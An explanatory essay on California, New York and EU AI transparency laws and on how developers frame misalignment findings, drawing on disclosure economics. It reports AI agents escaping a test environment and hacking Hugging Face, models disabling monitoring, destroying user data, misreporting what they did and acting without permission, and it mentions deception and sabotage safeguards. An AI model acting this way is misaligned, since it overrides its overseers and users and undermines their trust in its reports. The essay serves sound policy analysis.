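# Mandatory AI transparency laws and how developers frame misalignment findings

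## What the laws require and where developers keep discretion

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules that require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish safety documents and report certain incidents to a public authority. Some of what they must report concerns models doing things nobody at the company intended. Because the companies write these reports themselves, it is unclear whether a legal duty to report reduces the spin they put on such findings or only changes its form.

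The major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. California's legislature acted because it found that some developers did not report consistently or sufficiently, and it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", according to the enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A statute can make reporting mandatory and fairly standard, but making it objective is harder.

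A misalignment finding is evidence, from testing or use, that an AI model pursues ends or takes actions its developer did not intend. Framing is choosing what to say about a finding, how to word it, when to say it and to whom. Anyone who reports a finding has to frame it, so framing is not wrong in itself. Spin is framing that leads readers to think a finding is more or less serious than the evidence supports.

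Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 coding tasks, and in 12 of them the model switches off a logging tool it was told to leave running. The developer could write, "In about 1% of runs, the model took overly eager steps to complete its task," or "The model disabled its own monitoring." Each sentence is true, but neither makes clear both what the model did and how rarely it did it.

Real cases are harder to interpret because the people describing them usually have something at stake. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of an offline test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what highly capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney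 General, sued the company on 16 November and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI". OpenAI's wording directs attention to the technology, while Bonta's directs it to the company's management and is also framing, since he is a litigant.

### The three regimes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper law firm client alert, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The act is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new act dropped the earlier bill's yearly audits by independent assessors, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties tied to the cost of the computing power used in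 training.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the act's obligations fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and publish a much less detailed transparency report, which covers items such as the release date and supported languages but needs no summary of risks. The act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

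The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The word "misalignment" does not appear in the act, and most of the act's duties apply to a misalignment finding only if it bears on catastrophic risk or amounts to one of four kinds of "critical safety incident".

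According to a Future of Privacy Forum description from before the governor acted, the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." It would also have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The codified article, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

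The amendment replaced the earlier text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and removed the ban on release. Most of the remaining differences make New York stricter than California. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while a Californian framework need only describe how the company "approaches" it. New York also sets up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and that office can write rules, including ones that add reporting or publication requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the equivalent filings but has no such general power under SB 53.

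The European Union's AI Act imposes these duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means models at or beyond the frontier of capability. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the relevant Code of Practice chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. In a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the European Commission updated it.

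The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that these powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories by September 2026. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and was still not on the Commission's list a year later. A company that has not signed must still meet its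 legal duties and show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But it has not committed to the Code's particular deadlines and documents.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Frontier AI framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | The same two documents, with the framework "in detail" | Summaries of the safety framework and Model Report, if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
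| Incident deadlines | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Confidential filings | Internal-use summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies; incident reports | The same filings, but the state office must agree to any other schedule | Full Model Report to the European AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them; incident reports |
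| Whistleblower rules | No gagging of, or retaliation against, staff responsible for incident risk; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No whistleblower section | Non-retaliation is one example of a "healthy risk culture" in the Code; the EU's whistleblower directive applies separately |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the state office can fine developers over missing or false registration statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
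| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act as adopted |

The internal-use summary covers catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models, such as running an unreleased model as a coding agent on its own systems. The Model Report is the safety document that a signatory of the Code sends to the AI Office for each covered model, and it requires much more than a Californian transparency report. A signatory must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

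The penalties differ by more than the table suggests. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, California's maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The European ceiling rises with turnover. However, the American caps apply per violation, and neither statute has a rule for counting violations when, for example, a company repeats one misleading sentence in several documents. The EU fines companies for breaching the AI Act itself, so a company can depart from the Code without penalty if it meets the Act's requirements another way.

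As of 1 December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. The main attempts listed in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) are an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic co-author is reworking it to displace only less stringent state laws. Democrats take over both chambers in January.

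### Six points at which a developer can shape a finding

Between a model's behaviour and the public's impression of it, a developer makes six choices:

1. whether to test for the behaviour
2. how to classify the result
3. whether to disclose it
4. in what words
5. when
6. to whom

Neither American statute names a test that a developer must run, and a developer has no result to report from a test it didn't run. Large developers set their own thresholds and methods in their frameworks, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. Developers therefore use most of their discretion when drafting the framework, and a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. The transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer can lawfully report that they took no part unless its framework promised more.

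The Code leaves developers less discretion. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and it must cover loss of control. The Code attributes that risk partly to "misalignment with human intent or values", so a signatory would struggle to argue that its testing need not cover misalignment, though it still designs many of the tests.

The developer usually decides whether an event is a reportable incident, a lesser safety problem or an ordinary bug before any official has seen the evidence. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Californian and New York offices, but they seldom see a company's internal test logs.

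The Hugging Face attack could be classed as a security failure, because the test environment had holes in it, or as a misalignment finding, because the agents did things no one had directed them to do. OpenAI's announced remedies, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, fit both readings: more isolated test environments and more money for intervening quickly on "misaligned behavior". A company that called the attack only a security failure would be accurate but would omit the agents' undirected behavior, which matters most for later models.

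In New York, the 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal determination. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the act does not define that word.

In both states, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to third parties for use. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, even if its test results are alarming. The developer may have to include those results in an internal-use summary or an incident report, but the public sees neither.

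Voluntary disclosure has filled some of the gap, but unevenly. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI and other companies have disclosed a series of incidents in which agents broke out of their intended limits, often weeks or months after the event and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for such disclosures and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is broader than either state's incident rules require.

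The American statutes require large developers to provide "summaries" of their risk assessments and results, but do not prescribe a format or a minimum level of detail. The main constraint on wording is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

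Signatories of the Code must hand over much more raw material. The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, plus at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the logging example, an official who reads the transcripts can judge whether "overly eager" was a fair description. Five samples would probably miss a behaviour that appears in 12 of 1,000 runs, but the AI Office can ask for a larger random set, and signatories must supply any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. Where publication is necessary, signatories need only publish a summary with high-level descriptions.

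Developers must report incidents by set deadlines. For every other finding about a new model, the timing under the American laws depends on the release date, which the developer chooses. A result from the early months of training can wait until launch day and then appear inside a long system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, because both states accept a system card as the transparency report. Neither state requires a developer to correct that report in light of later evidence unless it releases a substantially modified version of the model. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", and near misses can provide such grounds.

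The Code also lets a signatory send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the signatory supplies an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public will instead get a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A company could therefore make every required filing while telling the public much less than it tells officials.

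California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. The reply, as NPR quoted it, neither confirmed nor disputed the number. According to Reuters, the state's claims rest on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, which California had long before SB 53.

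## Why a duty to disclose can move spin instead of removing it

Since the late 1970s, economists have studied when sellers will tell buyers about faults in their products. A developer with a misalignment finding is in much the same position as a carmaker with a bad crash test. It knows something its readers would like to know, and it decides how much to tell them.

In theory, no disclosure law is necessary under some assumptions. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that sellers will volunteer bad news as well as good, because buyers take silence to mean something worse. Much of the later work is about which of these assumptions fail in practice. A legal duty to disclose makes up for some of those failures but not others.

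### Why silence should give bad news away

Suppose five developers each run the same test for misaligned behaviour, which gives a score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). Each gets a different score, and readers know this but not who got which. If all five keep quiet, readers assume the average, 3, for each of them. The developer with a 1 looks better if it publishes. Once it does, the average among the silent developers rises to 3.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes too. The average rises to 4 and then to 4.5, and the developers with a 3 and a 4 publish in turn. Only the developer with a 5 stays silent, so readers can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling.

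Unravelling requires readers to know that a result exists and to assume the worst if the developer doesn't publish it. Publishing must also put little burden on the developer, and the developer must be unable to pass off an invented score as real. Laws against false statements make inventing scores riskier, but the other conditions often don't hold.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop before every firm discloses when readers can't tell whether a firm has any information. If five more developers never ran the test, the fair guess for each of them is 3. The developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 still publish. The five that didn't test and the two with scores of 4 and 5 stay silent, and their average is 24/7, or about 3.4. Readers treat each silent developer as a 3.4, so the developer with a 4 does better by saying nothing, and the developer with a 5 gains even more.

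Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same pattern in a more general setting. Firms with bad results ride "on the coattails" of firms that have no results. Readers therefore think worse of the untested firms than they deserve (3.4 instead of 3, in the example). The untested firms would like to prove they have nothing to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a company doesn't know something.

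This problem is probably worse for AI than for most products. A misalignment test may be a few hundred automated conversations that one employee ran in an afternoon, and people outside the company may never hear about it.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper added a cost of publishing. In the earlier example where all five developers ran the test, a cost equivalent to 0.75 points in readers' opinion would not stop the developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 from publishing. Publishing would improve readers' opinion of the developer with a 4 only from 4.5 to 4, which isn't worth the cost, so that developer would stay silent, along with the one with a 5.

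AI developers can have good reasons to stay quiet about a misalignment finding. A precise account of how a model got past its monitoring could help an attacker, reveal training methods to competitors, or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. But readers can't tell a developer with a good reason for silence from one that is merely embarrassed.

Readers may also not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player held private information and the other had to guess it. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many guessers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback about what the other player had known. Readers of AI safety documents rarely get such feedback, because they learn what a system card left out only if an outside researcher,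 a former employee or a court case reveals it.

Voluntary disclosure can therefore leave a good deal hidden. A duty to disclose would make the developers with a 4 and a 5 publish their scores, but they might not have run the test if they had known they would have to publish.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If knowing about a problem creates a duty to publish it, one way to avoid publishing is not to find out.

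In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached what they called a paradoxical conclusion, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller ran the test and disliked the result, so the seller has to test and publish to escape suspicion. If the law requires sellers to publish whatever they know, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller that publishes nothing has no test result, so its silence no longer suggests a bad one.

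Suppose a test for some misaligned behaviour has a 0.3 chance of revealing a severe problem. Publishing a severe result costs the developer 10, perhaps in lost customers and legal fees. Knowing the result is worth 2, because engineers can use it. Running the test costs nothing, and readers don't react to silence at all. The developer's choice then depends on the rule:

- If silence is free, the developer runs the test, keeps any severe result to itself and gains 2.
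- If it must disclose the results it knows, testing yields 2 − (0.3 × 10) = −1. The developer doesn't test.
- If it must both test and disclose, it has to accept the −1, and the public learns the result.

On these numbers, a duty to disclose known results is worse than no duty, because nobody finds out about a severe problem that the developer would otherwise have discovered and could have fixed.

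The result changes if readers penalise silence. Suppose the developer loses 10 times the probability that readers assign to a severe problem. If readers are certain of a severe problem, the developer loses 10, as before. If they know only that nobody has tested the model, they put the probability at 0.3, and the developer loses 3.

Under the duty to disclose known results, testing still yields −1, but not testing now yields −3, so the developer tests.

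Without a duty to disclose, developers have an even stronger incentive to test. A developer that tests gets a clean result 70% of the time and can publish it to escape suspicion. The rest of the time, it stays quiet and is no worse off than if it hadn't tested. If readers assume that silent developers haven't tested, a silent developer loses 3, and testing is worth 2 + (0.7 × 3) = 4.1. As testing becomes normal, readers grow more suspicious of silence. If they come to treat it as proof of a severe problem, the loss rises to 10, and testing is worth 2 + (0.7 × 10) = 9.

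| Value of testing to the developer | Readers ignore silence | Readers penalise silence |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | 2 | 4.1 to 9 |
| Duty to disclose known results | −1 | 2 |

The duty makes testing less valuable in both columns, but testing becomes a losing choice only when readers ignore silence. Under the duty, even a small penalty for leaving a model untested is enough to make the developer test, as long as it is greater than 1. The duty can still matter when readers are sceptical, because real tests cost money. If this test cost 4, a developer facing sceptical readers would run it voluntarily but not under the duty.

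Polinsky and Shavell derive the same comparison for firms in general. Write *h* for the harm a product causes, π(*h*) for the firm's profit when buyers know that harm, and *s* for the harm buyers expect from a firm that stays silent. Leaving aside the cost of the test, its value to the firm is:

- under a duty to disclose: E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])
- under voluntary disclosure: E[max(π(*h*) − π(*s*), 0)]

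E is the average over all possible results. Under the duty, the firm compares its average profit after testing with its profit when buyers assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, the test is always worth more to the firm, because it can gain from good results and hide bad ones, and because buyers think worse of a firm that publishes nothing.

In this analysis, testing still has value to a firm under the duty because a firm that knows its product's risk can set its price accordingly. With a straight-line demand curve, for example, profit is proportional to (*a* − *h*)², where *a* is a constant and *h* is the harm. If *a* is 10 and the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6, a firm that tests earns 64 or 16, an average of 40. A firm that doesn't test earns 36. But with this demand curve, the information is worth twice as much to society as to the firm, so firms still test too little.

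Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they find no simple condition that determines which. Their argument for voluntary disclosure is that firms will test more, and so discover and publish more good news. That argument is much weaker for misalignment, because the main reason to want the findings is to learn about the severe ones, and a voluntary rule lets developers hide those.

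Their analysis also assumes that any harm from a product falls on its buyers, which gives them a strong reason to penalise a firm for not testing. But the catastrophes that SB 53 covers would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer. Customers may therefore care less about missing tests than the theory assumes, which would bring the developer closer to the situation in the left-hand column of the table.

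Polinsky and Shavell find that a disclosure duty makes no difference if firms must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, because customers then don't need to know the risk. That assumption seems a poor fit for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

How much of this applies to a real developer depends mostly on how useful the test result is to its engineers. If knowing the result were worth 4 instead of 2, the developer would test under any of these rules. Many misalignment tests are probably that useful. A coding agent that deletes files it was told to keep is a bad product, and its developer will want to know how often this happens. A test of whether the model would resist being replaced by a successor has less obvious commercial use, and a bad result would make worse headlines, so a duty to disclose should discourage tests like this most.

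Punishing concealment can also discourage companies from disclosing good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016) found this effect in *No news is good news*, which studied companies that face lawsuits for withholding bad news. When hiding bad news is legally risky, investors worry less about a company that says nothing, so the company has less reason to advertise good results. Marinovic and Varas still think a stricter legal environment can be an efficient way to get information to investors. In AI, though, losing good news would matter because other researchers want to know which tests found nothing.

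A duty to disclose known results also works only if the authorities can discover what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can, at least some of the time, because a state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty with laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. With enough access, an outsider can test whether a developer used the data it disclosed, but checking that it disclosed everything is much harder because the outsider has to know what to look for. For the same reason, it is much harder to check that a list of misalignment findings is complete than to check the findings on it.

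### Why the choice of test matters

A regulator could require tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, a duty to disclose would no longer discourage testing. But regulators can only require tests they have thought of. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test their products against a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

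AI developers have more freedom than mattress manufacturers to choose their own tests. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) explains why this freedom is valuable even to a company that reports every result truthfully. Their main example is a prosecutor who chooses which kind of investigation to run and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. Even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works, the prosecutor can win more convictions with an imperfect investigation than with one that always reveals the truth.

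In an AI version of the example, 30 of 100 new models have a severe problem. A large customer will buy a model only if the chance of a severe problem is at most one in eight, so without any test it buys none. A thorough test catches all 30 bad models, and the customer buys the 70 that pass. A weaker test catches only 20 of the 30, so 80 models pass, including 10 with a severe problem. That is exactly one in eight, so the customer buys all 80.

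No developer has lied or withheld a result, yet developers have sold ten more models with the weaker test, every one of them with a severe problem. If the customer knows how weak the test is, its belief matches the evidence, so there is no spin, only less evidence than a better test would have provided. Spin enters if the customer mistakes the weak test for the thorough one and believes that a model that passed has no chance of a severe problem, when the true chance is one in eight. The developer then has a reason to weaken the test further, which would backfire with a customer who understood the test, because that customer would stop buying.

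A duty to publish results doesn't restrict how a developer designs its tests, and may even make that choice more important. If a developer can no longer hide failed tests, designing tests that its models rarely fail becomes one of the few ways it has left to avoid reporting bad results.

Companies can also choose tests that give coarse results. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose both which test to run and whether to disclose the result, and finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. The published version, *Test Design*, gives the example of a doctoral candidate who submits a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job and will mention the journal's response only if it is positive.

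A developer does something similar when it reports that a model "did not reach our threshold for concern". This is much less informative than the number of runs in which the model switched off its logging tool, particularly if the developer also chose the threshold. DeMarzo and colleagues argue that a public authority could help by raising the standard for a pass. Neither American statute sets such a standard.

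### Truthful reports that readers misjudge

A developer that has run a good test and must publish the result still decides how to present it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, designed an experiment to isolate that decision. In each round, one player saw a secret whole number between 1 and 10 and had to report it truthfully to another player. The sender could choose only how complicated to make the report, either giving the number itself or having a computer break it into as many as 20 numbers that added up to it. Senders wanted the other player to guess as high as possible, while the guessers wanted to be accurate. After each round, both players saw the secret number and the guess.

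Senders used complexity mainly to hide bad news. They tended to send 5 numbers or fewer when the secret number was 8 or more, and 15 numbers or more when it was 3 or less. For secret numbers in between, they sent 15 or more about a third of the time. This worked, because guessers who received complex reports guessed too high when the secret number was low or middling.

Practice did not solve the problem. In earlier experiments in which players could stay silent, repeated feedback eventually led to almost full disclosure. In this experiment, more than half of the reports still contained more than five numbers in the second half of the rounds, and senders still benefited from complexity. The rules prevented silence and lying, so senders with something to hide made the truth harder to work out, which is fairly direct evidence of displacement, at least in a laboratory. The results also suggest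 that readers learn to distrust silence more easily than they learn to cope with a confusing report.

The players' answers suggested that they understood what senders were doing but overestimated their own ability to do the sums. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* is more cautious and says that either naivety or overconfidence could explain the mistakes. The difference matters for policy because warning readers that companies bury bad news would help naive readers but do little for those who already know this and are confident they can find it.

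Adding up numbers is only a rough approximation of reading a system card. The players had nobody to help them, whereas journalists and rival researchers read a major system card closely within hours and publish what they find. A report can also be long for good reasons. *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a theoretical paper on company reports, treats complexity as a way either to give investors more precise information or to confuse them. Managers in that analysis issue complex reports after both very good and very bad news. The length of a system card is therefore weak evidence of spin. Stronger evidence would be that its bad results were consistently harder to understand than its good ones.

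### What to expect at each point of discretion

If disclosure duties move spin instead of removing it, spin should shrink where a duty applies and persist or grow where none does. If spin shrank everywhere at once, this theory would be wrong. The predictions below assume that a developer wants its models to look safe. A developer that gains from sounding alarming would spin its findings to make its models look more dangerous.

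These predictions vary in how well supported they are. The prediction about wording has experimental support, while the one about testing depends heavily on how readers interpret silence. The predictions about classification, timing and audience extend the theory to choices that these papers mostly don't study.

1. Whether to test: developers should run fewer tests that could embarrass them and are of little use to their engineers. Because the American laws hold large developers to their own frameworks, the first sign may be frameworks that promise fewer or vaguer tests. The effect should be smaller under the EU Code, which requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. It should also be smaller if outsiders keep track of which developers have run which tests, since an untested model would then cost its developer more.

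2. How to classify the result: because the developer usually makes the first call, borderline events should tend to end up just outside the reportable category, as security faults or ordinary bugs. New York should see less of this than California, because its deadline can start running from the facts alone.

3. Whether to disclose: this is where a duty should do the most good. Developers should hand over more of the severe findings that they already have. Findings about models that companies use only internally should still rarely reach the public, and some readers will wrongly take the lack of news as reassurance. Developers may also publish fewer clean results than they used to.

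4. In what words: bad results should come with more technical detail and more qualifications than good results in the same document, and should sit further from the summary. A ban on false statements won't prevent this if every sentence is true.

5. When: delay is a temporary form of silence, and it works for the reason that Dye identified. Until a developer publishes, readers can't tell whether it has found anything. Incidents with fixed deadlines should come out roughly on time. Other findings should cluster around product launches, when the developer has good news to announce as well.

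6. To whom: developers should be bluntest with readers who can check what they write. An official who can demand transcripts should get a plainer account than the public does, and the difference should be greatest where the law keeps the official's copy confidential. If the public and confidential accounts of the same events turned out to match in both substance and tone, that would be strong evidence against displacement.

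## Published safety frameworks and model reports

Developers' safety frameworks and system cards are public, so they are the easiest place to check whether disclosure duties make developers test less or write more vaguely. Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

### What a large developer must publish

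The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics on which a large frontier developer's framework must describe the company's approach:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
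4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces) from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
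9. governing the company so that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Misalignment enters the list mainly through the last item, since a model that gets around its developer's oversight is usually doing something nobody intended.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act sets no standard for the justification, so it would probably be enough to state that competitors make no such promise. The act also doesn't clearly require the developer to publish the new version before it releases a model under it.

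The transparency report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps the developer took to follow its framework. This requirement covers only assessments the developer carried out under the framework, so a company whose framework promises few tests has little to summarise.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The committee also listed requirements that legislators had dropped as they narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. One earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, and another would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers now submit those assessments to the state in confidence.

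The developer therefore sets the thresholds, chooses the tests, and decides whether to report a result as a rate, a score or an adjective. It has to explain its redactions but doesn't have to mark what it leaves out of a summary. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) summarizes a longer internal report on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said the longer version included details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to leave those details out, but readers can't check how much of the omitted material is of that kind.

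### Misalignment findings outside the duty

Most of the misbehaviour engineers see falls far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so developers don't have to include it in a transparency report.

OpenAI found that its Codex models, which write and run code, were more likely to try to destroy data when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI described this misalignment finding in the system card even though SB 53 gave it no evident duty to do so, since lost files on a customer's laptop are not a catastrophe.

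The duty to publish a transparency report also depends on release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled it because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI volunteered this information, and it did not have to publish a transparency report for a model it did not release.

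One argument for limiting the duty this way is that a law covering every unwanted deletion would bury serious findings under trivial ones. But the developer usually decides whether a finding has anything to do with catastrophic risk. A model that lies about finishing a task may just be unreliable, or it may be showing early signs that it would lie to people trying to control it. One developer could include the result in its assessment of loss of control and another could treat it as a quality problem, without either clearly breaking the law.

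### Why a binding promise rewards vague wording

Suppose a cautious developer promises in its framework to run 1,000 coding tasks before each release and to hold back any model that switches off its logging tool in more than five of them. A rival promises only to "assess loss-of-control risks as appropriate". Both then find that their models switch off the tool in 12 of 1,000 tasks. The cautious developer must delay its model, or rewrite its framework and publish a justification, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million. The rival can release its model the same day because it has kept its promise.

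*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the nonprofit watchdog that accused OpenAI. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston said of developers, adding that they are only required to follow the rules once they are set.

A developer concerned only with its liability in California would do best to write as little as the ten topics allow. But customers and employees may trust precise promises more, and New York will require detailed frameworks from January 2027.

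However, developers were already writing vaguely before the law gave them this reason to. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, studied a framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. They classified each provision by whether it demanded, encouraged, discouraged, refused or merely allowed an action, and concluded that the framework did not guarantee any risk mitigation. Vague wording in a 2026 framework is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 encourages vagueness, unless the wording is vaguer than before.

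### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI had treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was this capable, but it applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

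In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed not to deploy a High model until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Many of the safeguards for a High cyber model are meant to stop people from misusing it, but the framework also covered misbehavior by the model itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, interpreted it as requiring safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a High cyber model internally at large scale. Cybersecurity was the only category that triggered this requirement.

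The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised, which were meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke a promise that SB 53 had made binding five weeks earlier.

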